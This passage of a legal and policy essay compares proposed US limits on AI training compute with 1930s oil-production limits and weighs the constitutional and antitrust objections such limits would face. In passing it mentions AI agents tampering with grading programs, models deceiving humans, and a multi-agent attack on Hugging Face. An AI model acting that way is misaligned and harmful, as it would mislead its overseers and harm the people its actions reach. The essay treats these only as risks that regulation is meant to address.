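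However, an AI company that holds back does not lose its assets to a rival the way an oil owner did. Under the rule of capture, Brown lost the oil that flowed to Adams's wells. When OpenAI trains a new model, Anthropic still has its own models, data and chips. It may lose customers, staff and investors, but every business faces that risk in ordinary competition.

AI companies share exposure to the harm with everyone else. Oil owners who cooperated got more oil between them, which made up for some of what the limit took from them. An AI company that slows down bears the loss itself, while almost all of the added safety goes to people who own no part of the company. This strengthens the case for public action in one way, because the company has less reason than an oil owner to restrain itself. But it also removes half of the argument in *Champlin*, where the judges were protecting each owner's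 fair chance at a common reservoir as well as preventing waste. No AI developer has a comparable claim against another for training too fast.

It is also unclear whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said much the same about other countries. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If they meant it, each would rather slow down with the others than race, but they lack a way to check on one another. Embedded evaluators might then achieve most of what a binding limit would. If even one serious competitor would race regardless, only a rule with penalties will hold.

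Promises like these are easy to make while nobody is pausing. Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Oil companies had the same difficulty when their agreement to limit the Yates field looked like price-fixing.

Competition may also push companies towards caution. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If the effect were strong enough, private restraint would work and a training limit would be harder to justify. He does not think it is strong enough on its own, or he would not be asking for legislation. thezvi thinks the strategy makes matters worse, because Anthropic has to build powerful models to have this influence,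 and its rivals speed up in response.

### Whether less training means less danger

Pumping oil more slowly directly preserves pressure in the reservoir. A training limit could reduce danger by keeping models less capable than they would otherwise be and by giving researchers time to learn how to control them. Amodei relies mainly on the second effect. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies use it for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend.

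Marshall and Meyers did not count mere delay in oil production as conservation, but delay may be the whole benefit of an AI training limit. Delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way or to carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones.

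By the same argument, a very low ceiling could do harm. If researchers learn most from capable models, stopping development too early leaves them with less useful models to study, much as running a well below its minimum efficient rate leaves oil in the ground. A ceiling at about today's scale would avoid most of this problem, since Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" for this research. The pause in the House bill might not avoid it because, read literally, the bill would forbid a developer to retrain an advanced model even to fix a dangerous flaw. However, Sanders and Casar do want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

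Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. A barrel measures the same amount of oil every year, but developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year (an invented rate), a developer could stay under a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations and after three years train a model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ today. Regulators would have to lower the ceiling every year to keep capability constant. Some dangers also come from how people use finished models. The attack on Hugging Face involved many agents working together, and a limit on training would not stop a company from running more copies of a model it already had.

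The largest doubt is whether a US training limit would prevent a catastrophe, because a dangerous model trained abroad can harm Americans too. An oil limit that worked only if other producers joined in was probably meant to support the price, but it would be wrong to infer a similar motive for a training limit, because preventing a catastrophe may also require other countries to join.

An American limit could still reduce catastrophic risk considerably for a while, even if no other country adopted one. Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, slowing those two would delay the most capable models anywhere in the world. The benefit would shrink as foreign developers approached the ceiling, and the limit might increase the risk once they passed it. Amodei refuses to support a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful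 AI first. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but their pause would take effect without either.

### A limit on new models, with the old ones still on sale

An oil quota reduced the number of barrels on sale that month, and refiners noticed at once. A training limit would restrict the training of new models but not the use of existing ones, so its nearest oil equivalent would be a ban on drilling new wells that let every existing well keep producing.

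Such a limit might even make AI services cheaper at first, because chips no longer used for training could run finished models for more customers. But customers would lose the better model they would have had next year, along with the price cuts that new competitors might have forced. These losses are hard to measure because a model that was never built has no price. Marshall and Meyers could at least start from a record of oil prices, but an economist studying a training limit would have to guess what developers would have built without it.

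In one respect, the claim that the market effect is incidental is more believable for AI than it was for oil. The argument about keeping old oil wells open depended entirely on limits raising the price. A model does not become less dangerous because customers pay more for it, so supporters of a training limit do not need to defend higher prices as a means to their end. If a limit only raised prices, they could not call it a partial success.

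### How leading developers could gain or lose

A leading AI company might still welcome a limit. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year from its best model, before running costs, and spends $12 billion a year training a successor because a rival would otherwise overtake it. That leaves $8 billion. If nobody may train a larger model, the company can cut most of the $12 billion and keep selling its existing model. Even if rivals catch up and competition reduces its revenue to $15 billion, it could have up to $15 billion left instead of $8 billion.

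An established AI company would gain more if the limit also kept out newcomers. The pause in the House bill would prevent a new company from training an advanced model, while an established one could apparently keep selling the models it had already released. That advantage would last only until the department applied the bill's other restrictions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. If regulators found those characteristics in models already on sale, the leading companies would lose products first.

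A limit could hurt leading companies in other ways. Their investors are paying largely for models that do not exist yet. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, which it could hardly reach with the models of 2026. A company that had borrowed to build data centres for training might not find enough paying customers to use them. Its technical lead would also shrink as competitors approached the same limit, and any foreign competitors not bound by the limit could overtake it.

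Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race whose pace he wants to influence, and that an industry should not police itself. Champlin similarly objected to umpires paid by its competitors. Alberto mentions, but does not adopt, a harsher reading that the essay was marketing ahead of the share sale. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI, whose owner Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

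Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest, but says that at other times it does not, or has little choice. Anthropic has also opened itself to outside evaluators without waiting for a law to require it. That would be inconvenient for a company with something to hide, but it does not slow Anthropic's training.

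In the first essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant that nobody falls behind if everybody slows down together, which is the usual way out of a race. But a cartel quota can also preserve each member's share of the market, so critics can argue that the sentence fits a commercial motive as well as a safety one.

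The charge of self-interest fits pacing better than it fits the ban. If leading companies mainly wanted to freeze the market while they were ahead, they would probably welcome a pause, but Amodei opposes it. The ban comes from two politicians who describe the companies as a threat. Its supporters include employees such as Scholz and the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, whose employers it would stop from building their next models. Protecting the leading companies' profits is therefore an unlikely reason for the ban, though the ban may still be unwise.

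### A limit tied to tests and a limit tied to forecasts

Motives are hard to establish, so it helps to look at what would make a limit change. Two hypothetical limits both start at 10²⁶ operations, assumed here to be the most the leading companies have used to train a model.

Under the test-based limit, no developer may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model until independent evaluators confirm that the developer's current models pass stated safety tests. In simulations, the developer's agents must keep to the targets they are given, not tamper with the grading program, and refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. A developer that passes may train up to a higher limit, and must pass harder tests to go beyond it.

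The forecast-based limit also keeps every developer to 10²⁶ operations. Each year officials forecast customer spending on AI services and raise or lower the limit in proportion. The statute's stated purpose for both limits is to prevent catastrophe.

| What happens | Test-based limit | Forecast-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand doubles, and models still fail the tests | Ceiling stays at 10²⁶ | Ceiling rises to 2 × 10²⁶ |
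| Demand halves, and models still fail the tests | Ceiling stays at 10²⁶ | Ceiling falls to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Every developer passes, and demand is flat | Ceiling rises | Ceiling stays at 10²⁶ |

The test-based limit works like an oil limit set at the maximum efficient rate, because it depends on the danger and not on sales. The forecast-based limit works like market-demand prorationing. If customers wanted larger models, it would let developers build them even if they failed the tests, and it would hold back models that had passed when demand was low.

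It is also harder to defend than its oil equivalent. Weak demand for oil could lead to physical loss, but unsold AI services involve no such loss. A defender might argue that regulators should protect companies' income when demand is weak, because companies short of money cut their spending on safety. Like the argument about keeping old wells open, this one depends entirely on protecting revenue. A rule requiring the safety work would deal with the problem without restricting anyone's training.

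Starting a training limit at the leaders' present scale is not suspicious in itself. Nobody can yet say what training scale corresponds to the invented oil field's safe 80,000 barrels a day, but people at least have some experience with the present scale. A temporary freeze at that scale while evaluators learn more would be easier to defend than the Railroad Commission's limit in East Texas was, provided the regulators actually ran the tests.

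A freeze would look much worse if it held each company at its present scale. Suppose two leaders have trained models at 100 units of computation and a newcomer has reached 20. Under a common ceiling of 100, the newcomer can grow fivefold and compete. If each company must stay at its present scale, the newcomer remains at 20. This resembles a commission dividing an oil field's output among its wells according to each well's potential. Safety would rarely explain such a limit, because a newcomer's model at 50 is unlikely to be more dangerous than a leader's at 100 if the newcomer takes the same precautions.

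A test-based limit can also protect the leading companies. If the tests cost $500 million to run, or evaluators write them around one company's methods, a small developer may fail even though it is more careful than a large one that passes. If nobody knows how to pass the tests, the limit becomes a permanent stop, and its supporters would have to justify stopping permanently.

The real proposals do not fit either type exactly. The pause in the House bill would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so it depends on neither test results nor sales. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. The yearly adjustment of the 10²⁵ threshold could follow evidence about capabilities or complaints from industry, depending on what the head of the department had to consider. Amodei defines pacing as companies taking the time to make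 their models safe and outside evaluators confirming that they have. This is closer to the test-based limit, though he has not said what tests a model would need to pass.

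## Legal objections to an AI limit that oil law did not settle

If a judge accepts that preventing catastrophe is a good enough reason for a training limit, that would nearly settle an ordinary challenge to an economic rule under rational-basis review. A developer could still argue that officials had no authority to set the limit, that it restricts speech, that its terms are too vague to support penalties, or that it puts competitors in charge. Oil producers made versions of all of these arguments except the one about speech, but the law has changed a great deal since the 1930s.

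### Authority under a general statute

The Texas Railroad Commission lost *MacMillan* because it had "usurped powers" its statute did not give it. Federal agencies now face a stricter form of that objection, the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political consequence. An agency cannot rely on a possible reading of vague statutory words.

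In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine to limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. A section of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had always based limits under that section on measures that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it based them on moving production from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and it projected that coal's share of American electricity could fall from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030. No existing coal plant could meet the new limits just by installing better equipment.

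Six justices rejected the plan without deciding whether it was a good one. They noted that the EPA had found this power in a rarely used section meant to fill gaps, that Congress had repeatedly refused to pass a similar programme, and that the EPA admitted it had no traditional expertise in running the electricity grid.

The latest major ruling is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies, because officials can use an emergency as a pretext for taking over Congress's powers. The other three justices in the majority thought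 an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

An agency that limited training inside the United States should expect most of the justices to apply the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous", which may be true for laws about foreign affairs. But the three dissenters in the tariff case had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and the main dissent argued for a foreign-affairs exception to the doctrine, not for abandoning it.

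Suppose Congress had told an agency only to "ensure the safe development of AI", and the agency capped every training run at 10²⁶ operations. The agency could point out that its statute is recent and specifically about AI, unlike the old section the EPA relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA*, and that a cap is an obvious way to make AI safer. A developer would answer that the words more naturally cover testing and security, and that Congress would not leave the future of such a large industry to such a vague phrase. Congress has also not passed bills to restrict training, but those bills have spent only a few months in committee, which is weaker evidence than Congress's repeated refusals in *West Virginia*.

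The developer would probably win. The agency would have a better chance if it stopped one company from training a larger model after its current model had failed safety tests, because that is closer to the normal work of a safety regulator.

A president who wanted to act quickly might use IEEPA instead. A training ban fits its wording better than a tariff does, because the law lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But according to *Learning Resources*, the threat must come mainly from outside the country, and the power covers only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas does not obviously qualify. Government lawyers could point to its foreign shareholders, but most large companies have some, so that reading would give the president power over nearly the whole economy.

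In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, because the order exceeded his authority under IEEPA, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Requiring companies to report information is less legally risky. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, another emergency law, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in 2025.

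### Finding a significant risk first

An agency with authority over AI safety might also have to show that the danger was serious before acting. The leading precedent is the Benzene case, decided in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Secretary of Labor set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. In 1978 the Secretary's agency, OSHA, cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents, from 10 parts per million of air to 1.

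Researchers had shown that benzene could cause leukaemia at high levels, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best". OSHA relied on a general policy that assumed no level of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then required the lowest level industry could achieve. Employers would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment, and about 35,000 workers would have breathed less benzene.

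The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the standard. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices on the main points, said that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, and that OSHA first had to show that benzene at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA objected that it would then have to wait for workers to die. Stevens answered that OSHA did not need to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty, and that judges should give it some leeway when it worked "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge".

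If the same rule applied to AI, a regulator would have to prove that a significant risk of catastrophe more likely than not existed. That is much easier than proving that a catastrophe itself was more likely than not. However, the U.S. Supreme Court did not say how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. Stevens's two examples are both about the risk to one person. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal.

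If larger models created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million Americans, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Industry witnesses in the Benzene case estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, which is a third of a death a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 90,000 for each worker. Each American's annual risk from the hypothetical AI event would be lower, at about 1 in 340,000. The AI danger is therefore 3,000 times larger if a judge counts total deaths, but only about a quarter as large if the judge counts the risk to each person. Total deaths seem the better measure for a law aimed at catastrophes, and Congress could avoid the argument by specifying that measure in the statute.

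The evidence would be a bigger problem. OSHA had to estimate the risk of low exposures from high exposures that had killed people, while an AI regulator would have to estimate the danger of models that do not exist yet from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. The regulator might presume that every model above a certain size is dangerous until the developer proves otherwise, but OSHA lost with a very similar policy. Stevens noted, though, that Congress had required industry to prove safety in some laws about toxic substances. Congress could put the same burden on AI developers.

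Stevens was interpreting one statute, so Congress can choose a different rule for AI. But he also warned that without a requirement to find a significant risk, the Act might give OSHA so much power that it was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down an oil law on that ground in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), because Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of hot oil without saying when he should do so. Congress passed the Connally Act the following month.

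Congress must give an agency some guidance when it delegates power to it, but the modern requirement is loose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a fairly general instruction to the FCC, which regulates telephone companies. Still, if Congress let an official change the AI training threshold every year, it should say what the official has to consider.

### Whether training a model is speech

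A developer could argue that the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, covers training. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets goals for the model's behaviour and shapes its guardrails. He compares these choices to the editorial control that the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that American laws on creating and distributing large language models regulate "pure speech".

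A cap on computation does not mention any subject or opinion, but it could still reduce how much people can express. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* sets out the argument that a main effect of such a cap would be less AI-generated prose, music and video. Concern about limits on the tools of speech has good precedent in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), where the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech.

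Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a system like ChatGPT produces a text, "no one thereby communicates". In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) makes a narrower argument about weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, but weights mostly serve as instructions to a machine.

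Judges have barely begun to decide these questions. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the issue said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to treat a language model's output as speech, and that the case later settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has asked lawyers to look for the facts that would best show that creating frontier AI is protected expression (quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

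Even if the law protects an AI model's outputs, it doesn't necessarily protect every step in making them. The law protects a newspaper's articles, but a fire inspector can still close its printing plant. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place. The Court saw no First Amendment issue because the state's reason for closing the shop had nothing to do with the books.

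A training limit resembles the New York closure in its purpose, since the danger comes from what a model could do, not from the opinions it might spread. But it resembles the Minnesota tax in its target, because it singles out a technology whose main product is text. The purpose should count for more, since the same models also write software and operate computers. A cautious judge could avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies by assuming that it does and asking whether the limit is justified anyway, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in the TikTok case.

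### What intermediate scrutiny would require

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok, which had over 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its content. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that targets content faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a much closer fit between the law and that interest.

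Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, accept that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but conclude that this does not rule out regulation. When TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress often has to act on forecasts without complete evidence, and that judges should give those forecasts "substantial deference". The Court took this view even though China had apparently not yet used TikTok in this way. The ruling is a very useful precedent for supporters of a training limit, because their case also depends on a harm that has not happened.

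However, Congress had evidence for its forecast. China had spent years collecting data on Americans, Chinese law could force companies to hand over data, and American officials had tried for two years to negotiate a milder solution. Under rational-basis review, a government lawyer can think of a justification afterwards, but under intermediate scrutiny a training limit would need hearings, findings and some evidence that models above the ceiling are more dangerous than those below it.

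The limit would not have to be the mildest one possible. A developer's argument that better isolation of AI agents would prevent most of the harm would defeat the limit only if the government had ignored a measure that had already proved effective. It also would not matter that a cap leaves companies free to run more copies of their old models, because the U.S. Supreme Court has said that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop".

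TikTok could have avoided the ban if its parent company had sold it, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted this in the law's favour. A training limit that developers could lift by passing safety tests would have the same advantage. The pause in the House bill lacks it, because developers could do nothing to end the pause. The part of the bill most open to legal challenge is the apparent ban on retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw, because it would restrict developers without making anyone safer.

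However, tests create their own speech problem. A fixed ceiling applies equally to a model that writes poetry and one that designs viruses, but a test of whether a model refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers. Salib thinks effective safety rules must "by technical necessity" restrict what AI systems say, which is why he wants to establish that their outputs are not protected speech. A test-based limit offers the best evidence that regulators care about safety, but it is also more likely than a fixed ceiling to face strict scrutiny.

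The government could reduce that risk by testing mainly what agents do, such as whether they break into computers without permission. It could also win under stricter review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. The government's interest in preventing mass deaths is at least as strong as its interest in fighting terrorism.

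A developer would have a better speech claim against an order about what values to teach a model than against a cap on computation, because a cap doesn't force anyone to express anything. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the Pentagon could not make Anthropic build a version of its Claude model willing to carry out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, so creating such a model would force the company to express values it rejects.

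Replacing the cap with a duty to disclose information would not end the legal argument either. State laws that impose such a duty on AI companies may also violate the First Amendment, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

### A law with two purposes

The government's two reasons for the TikTok law were to keep Americans' data from China and to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw. TikTok's lawyers accepted that protecting data was an important aim, but argued that the second reason was about content and tainted the whole law. They said Congress would not have passed it to protect data alone.

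The U.S. Supreme Court had never decided how to judge a law with one acceptable purpose and one disputed purpose, and it did not do so in the TikTok case. It assumed that the test TikTok proposed was correct and found that the law met it, because Congress would have enacted the law to protect data even without the disputed purpose. The House committee's report had dealt overwhelmingly with data, and no legislator seemed to have questioned the danger to that data. The justices were also wary of examining Congress's motives when the House had approved the law by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18.

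*Champlin* left much the same question open for oil. If Justice Butler had found that Oklahoma's commission also wanted to raise prices, and had applied the TikTok test, the state would have had to show that it would have limited the company to about 6 percent of its output even if nobody had cared about the price. That would have been difficult, because the figure was based on how much buyers would take.

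An AI training limit would be easier to defend in court if the congressional hearings and reports behind it were mostly about catastrophe. A few remarks about protecting American companies would probably do little harm. Complaints in Congress about chatbots' political opinions would do more, since they would suggest that the real target was speech. Judges would also have less reason to trust Congress's stated purpose if the limit passed by a few votes on party lines.

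This case has limited value as a precedent. The U.S. Supreme Court decided it a week after oral argument and stressed that its reasoning was narrow. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. The ruling also concerned a foreign adversary's control of a company, so the Court may have deferred to the government more than it would if the law restricted an American company.

### How exact a criminal limit must be

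Sanders and Casar's proposed ban carries prison sentences, so it must clearly define what it prohibits. In *Champlin*, the Court found "economic waste" too vague to justify seizing a producer's wells, but it found a limit in barrels clear enough.

A computation threshold has the same merit, since a developer can count its own operations. But the law must still specify which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve it afterwards. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ only if the later training counts. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶, counts both the initial and the later training.

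Each yearly change to the threshold also needs advance notice. Otherwise a training run that was lawful when it began could become a crime before it finished.

"Catastrophic risk" is much harder to use as the definition of a crime. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that increased prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was serious. The Court said it had no general objection to judging the risk of what a defendant actually did.

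A ban on training any model that "poses a catastrophic risk" would have the same defect as the law in *Johnson*. A developer would have to imagine a model it had not built, estimate the chance of disaster and guess what chance was too high. California's law defines the harm more precisely, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It still does not specify how likely the harm must be, but it uses the term "catastrophic risk" mainly to set out what developers must plan for and report, not to forbid training.

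The bill's definition of superintelligence is similarly unclear about which humans an AI system would have to match and on how many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some models already meet it. Congress could keep the broad term as an instruction to the agency and punish people only for disobeying a specific order.

A law can be somewhat less exact for companies than for ordinary people. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that businesses can study the rules in advance and ask officials to clarify them. It also said that a law is less likely to be too vague if it punishes only those who knowingly break it.

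### Limits set by the developers themselves

Leading AI developers know more than any official about how to train a large model, so a government might want them to set the limit. The main precedent against this concerns a law Congress passed in 1935 to stabilise the soft coal industry. If companies producing more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, their agreement bound the rest of the industry. The law also imposed a 15 percent tax on coal and refunded most of it to companies that accepted the scheme, which made it costly to stay out.

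In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Congress had given power over smaller coal companies to competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs, and called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". An AI law would have the same fault if it let the companies with most of the computing power choose a training ceiling for everyone. A leading company that had already trained a model using 10²⁶ operations could vote for a ceiling just above that and leave its rivals no room to overtake it.

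Developers may still advise the agency that sets the limit. Congress replaced the coal law with one that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, change or reject. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). It had also tolerated Oklahoma's use of umpires paid by oil producers, because the state commission made the decisions. An AI agency could therefore ask companies to propose safety tests, but it would need enough experts of its own to challenge the proposals. Otherwise the companies would in practice set the limit, and a court might miss this if it checked only who had signed the order.

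If AI developers agreed to limit training without a law requiring it, they would risk violating the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They would presumably argue that the limit protected the public. The engineers' professional society made the same argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) to defend its rule against members discussing fees before a client had chosen an engineer. It claimed that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings.

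The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a group of competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It called the society's argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act and did not consider whether the society was right about safety.

AI developers could try to distinguish their case from that of the engineers, who were suppressing information about price. A training ceiling would concern how companies make a dangerous product, and competitors often write safety standards together. That argument is a good defence of shared tests or of exchanging information about accidents, but a weak one for a ceiling, because the companies compete mainly on how capable their models are and would be agreeing to stop competing on that beyond a certain point.

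White House encouragement would not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to limit training. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep it from depressing the price, and they claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could get immunity only through the method Congress had laid down. The Defense Production Act provides a defence for some voluntary agreements between companies if the government approves and supervises them. But Congress meant these agreements to support national defence, and it is doubtful that an agreement to develop less AI would qualify.

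### What a clear Act of Congress would change

Suppose Congress passed a law that set a training limit, specified how to count operations, included a finding that larger models pose a significant risk, and put an agency in charge.

| Objection | After a clear Act |
|---|---|
| The agency has no authority | Removed, except for orders that go beyond the Act |
| Nobody has found a significant risk | Removed as a condition for the ceiling in the Act, though the agency would still have to give reasons for its own decisions |
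| The limit restricts speech | Remains, but the findings would help the government's defence |
| The penalties are too vague | Removed for the numerical ceiling, remains for undefined terms such as "catastrophic risk" |
| Competitors control the limit | An exemption from antitrust law would protect approved agreements, but *Carter Coal* would still forbid companies to bind their rivals |

Congress probably has the power to pass such an Act. In the 1930s the U.S. Supreme Court treated oil and coal production as local activities that Congress could not regulate as interstate commerce, but it abandoned that view within a few years. Training a model for sale across the country is plainly economic activity under the modern cases.

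A fixed number of training operations would be the easiest limit to defend against speech and vagueness claims, but a limit based on safety tests would match the danger more closely. Congress could combine the two by making it a crime only to train above a published number of operations without permission, and letting the agency use test results to decide who gets permission. A developer refused permission could still bring a speech claim against the tests, but nobody would go to prison for misjudging the risk of an unfinished model.
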